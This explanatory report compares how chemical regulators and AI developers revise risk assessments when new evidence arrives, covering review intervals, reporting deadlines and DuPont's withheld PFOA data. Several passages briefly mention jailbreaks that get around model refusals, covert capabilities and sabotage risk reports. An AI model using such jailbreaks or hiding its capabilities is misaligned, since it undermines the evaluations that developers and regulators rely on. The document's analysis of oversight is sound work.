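# Revising earlier risk assessments when new evidence arrives: procedures in chemical regulation and AI model evaluation

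## What a risk assessment contains and why it goes out of date

A risk assessment is a reasoned judgement of how likely something is to cause harm, and how serious the harm would be, under stated conditions. Government agencies have assessed chemicals in food, water and workplaces for decades, and most of the vocabulary of risk assessment comes from that work. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have also assessed whether a new model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks.

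People rely on an assessment for years after its publication, and in that time it can become wrong. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in food and animal feed, has published thousands of assessments. All of them depend on the methods and data that the assessors had at the time, as Hardy, Benford and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Scientific motivations and criteria to consider updating EFSA scientific assessments*. A prior assessment is a published judgement that is now in question, and a reassessment redoes all or part of it.

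### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm. EFSA's glossary entry *hazard* defines risk as the likelihood that the harm will occur under specific conditions. The risk from a substance depends on exposure, which is how much of it people take in and how often. For example, chewing linseed or bitter apricot kernels releases the hydrogen cyanide bound in them. Hydrogen cyanide is a poison and therefore a hazard, but BfR, the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, expects no ill effects in people who follow the consumption instructions, because the quantities are small.

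Two expert bodies can therefore seem to disagree when they are answering different questions. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, assesses only whether an agent can cause cancer. In the preamble to its Monographs, IARC (2019) commits to identifying cancer hazards even when the risk appears low. A fall in exposure can overturn a risk assessment without changing the agent's IARC classification.

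The terms apply loosely to AI. The hazard is a dangerous capability, such as writing attack software. Exposure depends on who can use that capability and what safeguards limit them. AI has no equivalent of dose, and the people who might cause harm adapt. For example, someone whose request is refused can reword the prompt and try again.

### A chemical assessment, step by step

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993), divides risk assessment into four steps: hazard identification, dose-response assessment, exposure assessment and risk characterisation. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) calls the second step hazard characterisation. According to its glossary entry for that term, this step should establish which health effects occur, at what dose, and in which groups of people.

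Suppose a laboratory feeds an invented substance to rats every day for most of their lives. At 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day the rats develop liver damage. At the next dose down, 10 mg/kg, they look no different from untreated rats. Toxicologists call that 10 mg/kg the no-observed-adverse-effect level, the highest tested dose without evidence of harm. (EPA gives good human studies priority over animal ones, but for most chemicals they do not exist.)

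Assessors then divide by uncertainty factors. One factor of 10 allows for the possibility that people are more sensitive than rats, and another for the differences between one person and the next:

10 mg/kg ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.1 mg/kg per day

The result is a guidance value, a daily dose that assessors judge to be without appreciable risk over a lifetime. EPA calls this the reference dose. EFSA sets a tolerable daily intake for contaminants and an acceptable daily intake for additives and pesticide residues. For an adult weighing 70 kilograms, a guidance value of 0.1 mg/kg per day comes to 7 milligrams a day.

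Assessors apply more factors when the evidence is thinner. For GenX, a group of industrial chemicals, EPA's *GenX Tox Assessment technical factsheet March 2023 Update* (2023) lists the two factors above and others for gaps in the database, for studies that found no harmless dose and for studies too short to represent long-term exposure. If the invented rat study had lasted only 90 days, a further factor of 10 would have lowered the guidance value to 0.01 mg/kg. Such a factor compensates for missing data, so assessors can remove it if a later study provides them. EPA noted in 1993 that an extra factor might give others an incentive to produce the missing data.

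The last two steps estimate people's exposure and compare it with the guidance value. If the highest intake estimated from surveys is 0.02 mg/kg per day, a fifth of the guidance value, EPA's rule of thumb is that there is probably little need for regulatory concern. EPA also warns against treating the guidance value as a sharp line between safe and unsafe, since its uncertainty may span a factor of ten.

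The starting dose is the weak point in this process. It has to be one of the doses the laboratory tested, and a small or insensitive study tends to miss effects and so give a higher starting dose. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the estimated effect at the supposedly harmless dose averages close to 10% for effects that an animal either has or lacks, and 5% for effects on a continuous scale, such as organ weight. EFSA therefore prefers a benchmark dose. Assessors pick a small change in the effect, fit several curves to the data from all the dose groups, and average them to estimate the dose that would cause that change. They normally use the lower end of the statistical range around that estimate as the starting dose and apply the same uncertainty factors as before.

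### An AI model evaluation, step by step

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first corporate safety policy for advanced AI in September 2023, and 11 companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the twelve policies and shows that they share a sequence of steps but name them differently.

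An AI risk assessment starts from a threat scenario, a plausible path from what a model can do to severe harm. For example, a person with basic training in biology might use the model to make a known pathogen. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of capability at which the scenario would become realistic. In the version of OpenAI's policy that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology when it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021, towards creating a known biological or chemical threat.

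The next part of an assessment is the tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much access to the model helped novices, tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests would do badly on such tests even if it were capable of the tasks, so evaluators add elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do. They use a copy that hardly ever refuses, supply tools and expert prompts, and sometimes train the model further on the task. METR found commitments to elicitation in only seven of the twelve policies.

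Suppose the invented model completes 40 of 100 test tasks, and the developer's experts had decided beforehand that a novice would get real help from a model that completes 60. The model is below the threshold, so ordinary safeguards are enough. (Real thresholds are mostly in words, which leaves more to judgement.) If the model reached the threshold, the developer would need stronger safeguards: filters that block dangerous questions and answers, monitoring of users, and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The developer would have to test these safeguards too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse a system depends on the developers' safeguards and on how they test them.

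The last step is a report. Companies that have signed the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send the EU AI Office a Model Report, which has to justify why a model's risks are acceptable. Anthropic has also published Risk Reports on all its deployed models since it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses numbered claims to make its case about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation the report lists is that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

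An AI risk assessment therefore ends in an argument rather than a number with a safety margin built in, as a chemical assessment does. Anthropic did try to include a margin, and its first policy mentioned a buffer of sixfold scaling between a model that passes its tests and one that would be dangerous. In October 2024 it admitted, in a statement still on its policy page, that its evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence (Anthropic, 2026).

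### Four ways a prior assessment becomes wrong

The most obvious reason an assessment goes out of date is new data. If a second laboratory finds that the invented substance weakens the rats' immune response at every dose above 1 mg/kg, dividing by the same factor of 100 gives a guidance value of 0.01 mg/kg. An intake of 0.02 mg/kg, which had seemed safe, is now twice the guidance value, though neither the substance nor its use has changed. EFSA's reassessment of bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics, followed roughly this pattern. For an AI model, the new data may be a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's refusals. METR observes that people may use jailbreaks discovered later to reach a capability behind those refusals. An assessment that relied on the refusals would then understate the risk.

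A new method of analysis can change the result of an assessment without any new experiments. Statisticians might refit the original rat data with benchmark-dose curves and get a starting dose of 4 mg/kg instead of 10, which lowers the guidance value to 0.04. More and colleagues wrote guidance that moved EFSA to a different school of statistics, and they warned that applying it to older assessments might produce different starting doses.

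Elicitation is the most important method in AI evaluation. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, or sampling many answers and keeping the best. In the invented case, those techniques might raise the model's score from 40 tasks to 65, past the threshold, without any change to its weights. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, and it may have been right, but it was judging tests it had run itself.

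Methods for testing safeguards also change. Anthropic has long paid outsiders to find jailbreaks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company has now built an automated system to do the same, and that in October 2026 it marked as complete its goal of matching all those outsiders combined. The new system may get past a filter that the outsiders could not.

A risk assessment can go out of date because the thing it assessed has changed. In chemistry, the product usually changes while the molecule stays the same. For example, a manufacturer switches to a cheaper process that leaves a toxic impurity, and the old study, which used purer material, no longer covers what is on sale. In AI, the model changes with every substantial update. Google DeepMind's policy, as METR quotes it, requires a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities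 or performs materially better, because the earlier reasons for accepting the risk may no longer hold.

The use can change too. IARC explained in an earlier version of its preamble that it names hazards even when their present risk is very low because new uses or unforeseen exposures could raise the risk considerably. If the invented substance moves from machine oil into the lining of food cans, and intake rises from 0.02 to 0.2 mg/kg, people are taking in twice the original guidance value, even though the toxicology is still correct. Similarly, an AI developer might release the weights of a model it had previously run only on its own servers. The model is identical, but anyone can now train it not to refuse requests, and the developer can no longer monitor what people ask. OpenAI's policy lists the release of weights among the changes that can make an existing report inapplicable.

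The main difference between the fields is that a molecule stays the same, while an AI model can change. A feeding study from 1985 and one from 2025 describe the same substance, so evidence accumulates, and IARC's experts weigh old and new studies together when they re-evaluate an agent. A developer can retrain a model, connect it to a web browser, or let it use more computation on each answer, and the earlier scores are then a poor guide to the system people are using. Even when the weights are frozen, outsiders keep finding better prompts and tools, which is why OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

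A chemical guidance value can prove too lax or too strict, and a good long-term study may well justify raising it. A finding that an AI model falls short of a threshold will mostly err by underestimating what the model can do.

Assessors can often tell which judgements new evidence might change. EPA's 1993 paper describes a rating of high, medium or low confidence for each reference dose, where low means that additional information could change the value.

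### Who assesses, and who produces the evidence

In chemical regulation the assessor is usually a public body, and much of the evidence comes from industry. EFSA judges risks in food and feed from studies that companies submit and from published research. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) evaluates the safety data that manufacturers and importers must supply to register a substance in the EU. In the United States, EPA assesses pesticides and industrial chemicals, also using company tests and the scientific literature. IARC convenes independent scientists who review existing evidence and classify cancer hazards only, and it makes no recommendations on regulation. According to EUFIC's *What are food safety risk assessments and why are they used?* (2025), in European food law the Commission, the member states and the Parliament, not the assessor, decide whether a finding calls for legal measures.

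AI developers mostly run the tests, judge the results and decide on release themselves. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive names makes the final decision. The EU AI Office reviews the Model Reports, but the developers supply the evidence for them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models itself, often before release, using access that the developers grant. METR also runs its own tests, chiefly of how well models carry out long tasks unaided, and reviews developers' assessments. This arrangement may change, as Amodei has proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, with regulators able to block a release, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

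Revision follows much the same order whoever does it. Before anything has gone wrong, the assessor sets a date, or an amount of change, that will trigger a review. New evidence then has to reach the assessor, who briefly checks whether it is strong and relevant enough to reopen the case. If it is, the authority or the developer may need interim measures, which are restrictions that apply until the question is settled. The assessor then redoes all or part of the assessment, and decision-makers change the limit, safeguards or permission that were based on the old one.

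## Setting the review interval, by time or by amount of change

Assessors can set the next review for a fixed date, such as ten years after approval, or after a fixed amount of change, such as a tenfold rise in the tonnage of a chemical or a fourfold rise in the computation used to train an AI model. Many systems combine the two because each misses something. A fixed date takes no account of how much has happened since the last review, and a tonnage limit does not trigger a review when a new study finds a substance more toxic than expected.

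### Approvals that expire and approvals that last

A review date has much more force if the permission ends on that date, as it does under EU pesticide law. Approval of an active substance, the ingredient that acts on the pest or weed, lasts up to 10 years at first and up to 15 after each renewal, as the campaign group foodwatch (2026) notes in criticising plans to lengthen both periods. The limit is seven years for "candidates for substitution", substances that regulators want replaced because of their hazardous properties.

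The manufacturer has to apply for renewal about three years before the approval expires, with studies that meet current requirements. It also has to show that the substance meets the approval criteria, which may be stricter than they were the first time. If it doesn't apply, the approval lapses and the products have to leave the market. One member state drafts the assessment, and EFSA organises the peer review. If either runs late through no fault of the manufacturer, the Commission extends the approval.

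In the United States, EPA must review each pesticide registration every 15 years, but a registration normally stays in force until somebody ends it, so a slow review does not hurt the manufacturer. EPA can order the manufacturer to produce missing data and suspend the registration if it refuses. To cancel a registration against the manufacturer's wishes, EPA has to open proceedings and present its case first, though the manufacturer bears the final burden of persuasion at the hearing.

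REACH, the EU's general law on chemicals, contains both arrangements. Companies must register any substance that they make or import at a tonne or more a year, and the registration has no expiry date. They also need an authorisation for each use of certain listed substances of very high concern, including some that cause cancer, and the Commission sets a review period for each authorisation. ECHA's committees have treated seven years as normal, twelve as long and about four as short. The holder must submit a review report, including a new assessment of possible substitutes, at least 18 months before the period ends. If the holder does so, the authorisation remains valid until the Commission decides; otherwise it ends.

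An expiry date on a permission gives the company a reason to want the review and to pay for the studies. Without one, a regulator or an outsider has to find the evidence, argue that it is strong enough, and spend staff time on reopening the case while the product is still on sale. The drawback is that regulators also have to review substances about which nobody has a new concern.

### The EU proposal to end most pesticide time limits

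That drawback is the main argument for a change the European Commission proposed on 16 December 2025 in Omnibus X, a package of amendments to food and feed law. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would make approvals of active substances unlimited in time by default. According to its explanatory memorandum, national authorities are so short of staff that they miss most of their legal deadlines, and they devote significant resources to renewals because approvals would otherwise expire. Applications for new substances, which the Commission expects to be less toxic, therefore wait longer. Most currently approved substances have already been renewed at least once.

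The proposal makes exceptions for candidates for substitution, which would keep their time limits, and for substances that fail the normal criteria but get up to five years because farmers have no other way to control a serious danger to plants. Regulators could also set a limit where the risk assessment justified it. Dupré and Kpenou (2025), in *European Commission confirms weakening of pesticide legislation*, point out that the Commission added uncertainties and data gaps to the exceptions only after an earlier draft had leaked. The Commission could still select substances for a full renewal or a narrower "targeted reassessment", and it would keep its existing power to review an approval at any time. Herbert Dorfmann, one of the two members steering the bill through the European Parliament, argues that "unlimited" does not mean "unconditional", according to Boursorama's *Pesticides : le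 vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026).

Opponents object that someone would have to start the review. At present, the manufacturer must prove a product's safety again to keep it on the market. *EU may abolish regular pesticide reviews*, a UA.News article relaying a report by France 24, explains that under the proposal the product would stay by default, and regulators or member states would have to start a procedure to restrict it. Friends of the Earth Europe claims that companies must update their safety information only during regular re-evaluations. That is an overstatement, because EU law already requires companies to report new signs of harm immediately. But this duty covers only what a company happens to learn. The company has to bring its whole file up to current standards only for a renewal or a review that someone else has started.

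The opponents' favourite example is chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that the EU approved in 2006. EFSA reviewed the insecticide and concluded in 2019 that it could not establish any safe level of exposure, and in January 2020 the EU decided to withdraw it. The case is good evidence that a scheduled review can catch a serious problem, but weaker evidence for the present system as a whole, because EFSA reached its conclusion 13 years after an approval that should have lasted no more than ten.

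PAN Europe's *Pesticide Action Network raises alarm over 49 pesticides facing unlimited approval* (2026) reports that Générations Futures, a French campaign group, counted 49 synthetic pesticides that would gain unlimited approval if the proposal took effect at the start of 2027, among them glyphosate and acetamiprid. The EESC, the committee through which employers, unions and other groups advise on EU laws, wants EFSA to have the right to call for a targeted reassessment, rather than leaving this to the Commission and the member states. Some governments opposed targeted reassessment altogether. Internal Council documents that foodwatch published show that Austria asked in the early summer of 2026 to delete the article on it. The Netherlands warned that longer approvals without targeted reassessment would lower the level of protection.

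The industry's complaint is mostly about speed. The head of a Belgian-Luxembourg pesticide trade association told the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT, in *Иска ли Европа да намали употребата на пестициди на своя територия?*, that approving a substance takes seven to nine years in the EU and two to three in Canada. Even if his figures are right, they concern new substances, and ending renewals would speed up those approvals only if authorities moved the staff they saved onto new applications. The savings from ending renewals are also hard to estimate. Gândul's *Drone pentru pesticide și mai puțină birocrație în ferme* gives the Commission's estimate of more than €428 million a year for companies and about €661 million for national administrations, but that covers the whole package, including matters such as spraying by drone and feed additives.

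On 30 September 2026 the member states agreed on a stricter position, under which only low-risk substances would get unlimited approval. The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* reports that other substances would be approved for 15 years at first and 25 years at each renewal, with exceptions. Swissinfo's *EU-Staaten gegen unbefristete Zulassung von Pestiziden* adds that glyphosate would keep an expiry date. In exchange for the longer terms, EFSA would regularly review the scientific literature and monitoring data, and new evidence of risk could lead to a reassessment.

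This looks like a better design than either of the others, because EFSA can search the literature often, while a full reassessment takes too much work to repeat as frequently. It would work only if somebody had to act on what EFSA found, and 25 years is a long time to go without requiring a manufacturer to redo its studies.

The law has not changed yet. Parliament had planned to vote in October 2026 but has postponed the vote twice. According to Agri update's *Pesticidy povolené na dobu neurčitou* (2026), talks between its political groups failed on 23 November, another round is due on 14 December, and the agriculture and environment committees could vote jointly in January or February 2027. Once Parliament has a position, it still has to negotiate with the member states. More than 2,000 scientists from 39 countries have signed an open letter against the proposal, and Boursorama reports that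 52 medical and scientific societies want it suspended pending an independent evaluation. Copa-Cogeca, the largest European farming organisation, welcomes the change, while the smaller Confédération paysanne in France has joined the protests.

### Review dates for AI models

Review dates for AI models in the EU and the United States come from developers' own policies, the voluntary Code of Practice and, in California, a transparency law. Developers do not need a time-limited permit to keep a model on sale, so the model stays available if a date passes without a review.

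Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, called for an evaluation at least every three months. A year later, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its most recent round three days late. It said the delay had given its teams time to refine their elicitation, which led to better evaluations. In the new version of the policy, Anthropic clarified how to count the interval and lengthened it to six months to avoid rushed work.

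An AI company that missed its own evaluation deadline by three days responded by doubling the interval from three months to six. The delay hardly matters, and the company had a serious reason for the change, since rushed elicitation can make a model look safer than it is. Two thorough tests a year can be more informative than four poor ones. Still, the company could extend its deadline without a regulator's agreement, which a pesticide manufacturer cannot do.

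Since February 2026 Anthropic has instead committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its deployed models, so a deployed model is still reviewed after a newer one appears. The policy changes more often than the reports are due. Anthropic issued version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by 26 May. One of those updates rewrote the definition of a capability threshold, which readers had found ambiguous. Anyone comparing two Risk Reports therefore has to check whether they apply the same definitions.

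The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice contains a similar six-month rule. A developer that has signed it must send the EU AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. There are three exemptions:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report.
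- The developer will put a more capable model on the market within a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model for every risk the developer has identified.

The exemption for an imminent release avoids assessing a model just before its successor needs a full assessment. But if the release is delayed, the old report becomes more out of date. The exemption for unchanged models is harder to judge, because outsiders may have learned how to get more out of a model that its developer has not changed. This problem is partly covered by a separate duty to update a report, whatever the date, if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. Older models can fall outside the six-month rule while many people still use them.

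Signatories also review their safety framework, the document describing how they assess and reduce risks in general, every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think that it has become inadequate or that they are not following it. They have to consider how they expect to develop and use models over the next 12 months, including models that do not exist yet, whereas regulators renewing a pesticide's approval mostly look back at the evidence on one substance. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted the Code itself to be reviewed about every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases.

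California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to review their published safety frameworks at least once a year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company.

Even a survey of the research can go out of date within a year. A large group of independent experts writes the International AI Safety Report for governments, and the first edition appeared in January 2025. The experts published shorter updates on new capabilities in October 2025 and on technical safeguards in November, instead of waiting for the next annual edition. The second full edition followed in February 2026.

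### Intervals set by amount of change

A rule based on change ties the next review to growth or a new use rather than to a date. REACH does this with tonnage bands, which start at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes per company per year. A company that makes 8 tonnes of a solvent a year, for example, needs only basic data. When production reaches 10 tonnes, the standard requirements include a 28-day toxicity study and a chemical safety report, and at 100 tonnes they include a 90-day study. When the company reaches a new band, it must tell ECHA what further information it needs.

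Tonnage is easy to count, but it is a crude measure of exposure. REACH counts each company separately, so ten companies making 9 tonnes each all stay in the lowest band, although together they make 90 tonnes. A hundred tonnes in sealed equipment may also expose fewer people than one tonne in a household spray.

The US Toxic Substances Control Act suits the spray better. It lets EPA issue a "significant new use" rule, which names uses of a substance that EPA wants to examine before they begin. When choosing which uses to name, EPA considers the expected volume and how much the use would change people's exposure. If EPA had listed consumer sprays as a new use of the solvent, a company planning to sell one would have to notify EPA at least 90 days before starting production and wait for its decision. As with an expiring approval, the burden would be on the company, but only for the change. This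 works only if someone at EPA thinks of the use in advance.

AI developers applied the idea of growth bands to effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. For example, a developer that doubles the computation and makes its algorithms twice as efficient increases effective compute fourfold. Anthropic's first policy required an evaluation at every fourfold increase and every three months. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, aimed for one at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an already trained model.

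The time limits were there because effective compute does not count gains from new tools, better prompts and more computation on each answer. The adjustment for better algorithms is also an estimate, usually the developer's own, so outsiders cannot check it the way they might check a chemical's tonnage.

Both companies have since moved away from the multiples. Anthropic's second policy, in October 2024, kept the fourfold increase as one sign that a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. The longer interval became the other sign, six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite relies on the regular Risk Reports, with updates in between when a new model is significantly more capable than those already covered. Google DeepMind replaced its sixfold rule with a broader test of whether a model has meaningful new capabilities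 or materially better performance.

For a time Anthropic also used one of its own models, Claude Opus 4.5, as the point of comparison. When it launched that model, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published the first, on Opus 4.6, in February 2026. By then it was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and the judgement had become more subjective than it liked. Deciding whether one model is clearly better than another is easier than deciding whether it has crossed a threshold defined in words. The rule is more likely to lead to an unnecessary report than to miss a necessary one, and an unnecessary report is the less serious mistake.

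The Code of Practice lets the developer choose the measure. Signatories must run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at points they define in advance by time, training computation, stage of development, user access or the tools a model can use. A worrying result should lead them to a deeper or full assessment. This is much like what the member states want for pesticides, with frequent light checks and less frequent full reviews. For deliberate changes, the Code is similar to the American new use rule. If a change to a model requires a new Model Report, the developer must finish the assessment before releasing the change.

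A limit set as an absolute number covers more and more ordinary models over time, so it needs its own review date. A multiple, such as the fourfold rule, avoids this problem because it moves up with each new model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so falls under the stricter rules, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who led the drafting of the Code had assumed that the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies with the most advanced models. In 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass the limit within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update it.

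### How much can change between two reviews

The effect of an interval depends on how fast things move within it. Suppose some measure of what the best AI models can do doubles every four months. (METR, for example, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete.) After t months the measure has grown by a factor of 2^(t/4):

- after 3 months, 2^0.75, or about 1.7 times
- after 6 months, 2^1.5, or about 2.8 times
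- after 12 months, 2^3, or 8 times

At this rate, Anthropic's move from three months to six between scheduled evaluations raised the growth over that interval from 1.7 times to 2.8 times. A developer that reviews its framework once a year has to allow for an eightfold rise between reviews. Growth also continues during testing, so if an evaluation takes a month, the best models may already score about 1.2 times higher on the day the results come out.

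The same formula gives the review interval for a chosen amount of growth. A developer that wants no more than a doubling between reviews has to review every four months, and one that will accept a fourfold rise can wait eight months. If progress speeds up and the doubling time falls to three months, growth between reviews on a six-month schedule rises from 2.8 times to 4 times.

The Code of Practice requires a safety margin that allows for capability improvements after the assessment, among other things, and the calculation shows how large that margin might have to be. Suppose a threshold were a value on this measure. A developer reviewing every six months would need its best model to score no more than about 36 per cent of that value (1 ÷ 2.8) to be confident of completing the next review before the next generation of models reached the threshold. Most of the growth comes from new models.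 A released model that nobody retrains improves only as people find better prompts and tools for it, and probably much more slowly.

However, none of these factors measures risk. Their size depends partly on the scale chosen. The invented model described earlier completed 40 of 100 test tasks, so its score could never grow 2.8 times, but the length of task it could manage might grow by far more. Harm also does not rise in proportion to capability. A model that can work on its own for twice as long may be no more use to a would-be poisoner who struggles to handle materials in a laboratory, but the same improvement could be decisive for someone who had failed at one last piece of planning. Risk can also fall while the measure rises, if the developer has built better filters, or jump when someone publishes a jailbreak for a model whose score has not changed.

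## Getting new evidence to the assessor

A review can only consider evidence that reaches the assessor, and much of the relevant evidence starts out with the company whose product is under review. A chemical manufacturer takes blood samples from its workers and hears from customers who fall ill. An AI developer holds logs of what people asked its models and what the models did. Outsiders see little of this unless the company shares it.

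A company usually loses by reporting evidence that its product is harmful, which can lead to a ban, a recall or a lawsuit. It has good reason to volunteer studies suggesting that a limit is too strict and to withhold those suggesting that it is too lax. An assessor who only waits for submissions will therefore see evidence that makes products look safer than they are. A company can also delay a study that might reveal harm. For example, EPA received one study of the weedkiller DCPA years after ordering the manufacturer to provide it.

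Regulators can weaken this incentive by making companies announce a study before anyone knows the result. Since March 2021, EU food law has required companies, and the laboratories they hire, to notify EFSA of each study commissioned to support an application. An application is not valid if it omits a notified study without a good reason. This rule does not cover studies that a company runs for its own purposes years after approval, so regulators rely on a duty to report for those.

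### Reporting duties and their deadlines

The main duties give companies anything from a day to a year. They also differ in what starts the clock.

| Rule | What the company must report | Time limit | The clock starts when the company... |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial chemicals (TSCA, section 8(e)) | Evidence of a substantial risk | 30 days, under EPA guidance | obtains the information |
| US pesticides | New facts about harmful effects | Usually 30 days; 15 days for a human death | receives the information |
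| EU pesticides | New information on potentially harmful effects | Immediately | has the information |
| EU industrial chemicals (REACH, Article 22) | New knowledge of risks | 6 months | learns of it, or should have |
| EU industrial chemicals (REACH, Article 22) | A revised safety report or revised advice on safe use | 12 months | identifies the need for it |
| EU Code of Practice for AI | Serious incidents | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | learns that its model was involved |
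| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act on advanced AI, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred |

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires companies to inform EPA "immediately", which EPA interprets in its guidance as within 30 days. The limit was 15 days until 2003, according to an EPA document on OMB.report, a site that republishes federal paperwork.

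EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a page of questions and answers, shows that little evidence is enough to require a report. Preliminary results count, and companies should report effects in animals without first deciding whether they matter for people. For the most serious effects, such as cancer and birth defects, a substance's presence on the market is enough evidence of exposure. This is sensible because a company that can judge relevance for itself will nearly always find a reason to wait. Once a company reports, EPA can decide whether the evidence justifies reopening an assessment.

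The American reporting duty covers what a company knows or could reasonably be expected to know, but it does not require the company to search for new evidence. Independent laboratories are often the first to see a result, but only their clients have a duty to report it to EPA.

Under REACH, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1435* (2020) requires companies to monitor all information relevant to the substances they have registered. They have more time to report new information than American companies because they must revise a whole registration dossier rather than send a warning.

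Suppose a laboratory study shows that the solvent in the earlier example damages the kidneys, and several companies have registered it jointly. If the finding changes their safety report, the lead company has up to 12 months from receiving the final test results to update the dossier. Another member may have to wait for this update before revising its own safety report, and then has nine months from the day ECHA confirms that the update is complete. The last dossier could therefore change 21 months after the lead company receives the results, plus the time ECHA takes to check the lead company's update. A manufacturer in the United States would have to send the same result to EPA within 30 days.

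The Commission set these deadlines because its latest general report on REACH had found that companies needed to get better at updating their registrations. The law had previously required updates "without undue delay", which is hard to enforce. The regulation contains no count of dossiers that companies had never updated, so it gives no baseline for judging whether the deadlines have helped.

APA Engineering, which sells compliance services, reports that ECHA and national authorities are now looking for missed updates, starting with substances on the authorisation list. For example, a company may have stopped making a substance without telling ECHA. That is much easier to check than whether a company is withholding an unwelcome study.

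Companies with an EU pesticide approval must report relevant decisions by authorities elsewhere, as well as new signs of harm. If Canada banned a product over a new health finding, for example, the company would have to tell European regulators about the ban.

### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont kept evidence about PFOA from EPA for almost 20 years while section 8(e) was in force. PFOA is a long-lasting fluorinated chemical that the company had used since 1951 in making Teflon products at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. EPA's head of enforcement, Nakayama (2005), in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont’s Alleged Failure*, gives the agency's account of what happened:

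- **June 1981:** DuPont has data from pregnant workers and their babies showing that PFOA crosses the human placenta. EPA has evidence of this only from laboratory animals.
- **1987:** DuPont understands that tap water in homes near the plant contains more PFOA than its own guideline allows, which is 1 part per billion. It confirms this in 1988 and 1991.
- **June 1997:** EPA has asked for "known toxicological information" on PFOA under the plant's waste permit. DuPont replies but leaves out the 1981 data.
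- **6 March 2001:** Robert Bilott, a lawyer in a class action against DuPont over drinking water, sends EPA documents that he obtained through the lawsuit.
- **July and December 2004:** EPA files two complaints against DuPont.
- **14 December 2005:** EPA announces a settlement covering eight alleged violations, seven of them under section 8(e).

EPA learned of the 1981 data from Bilott, who opposed DuPont in court. DuPont had not submitted them under EPA's reporting rule or in response to its direct request. In 2004, Bilott also supplied blood tests from 12 people who lived near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with about 5 for the average American. After EPA filed its complaints, DuPont handed over 41 boxes of documents. EPA already had most of the contents, but it found three rat studies that it thought DuPont should have reported in 1997.

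DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million and to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) called the $10.25 million the largest civil administrative penalty in its history. DuPont settled "without any admission of liability", according to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA*.

The law allowed a far larger penalty. For the 1981 data alone, EPA calculated a theoretical maximum of $183.8 million, from 5,709 days at $25,000 and 1,495 days at $27,500 after the daily rate rose. But EPA was not sure a judge would accept this figure. DuPont was ready to argue that the human data only confirmed animal results it had already submitted. The maximum would have fallen to $6.1 million if the judge had decided that the missing data did not directly disrupt EPA's work, or to $16.6 million if the judge had counted only the five years before the complaint.

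An earlier amnesty had also weakened EPA's case. In 1991 the agency invited companies to submit overdue reports and settle past violations, and 123 companies had done so by 1996. The amnesty brought in old evidence, but EPA's announcements left it unclear what companies had to report about contamination in the meantime. The judge in the DuPont case said she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the terms. EPA feared it might recover nothing for the unreported water tests.

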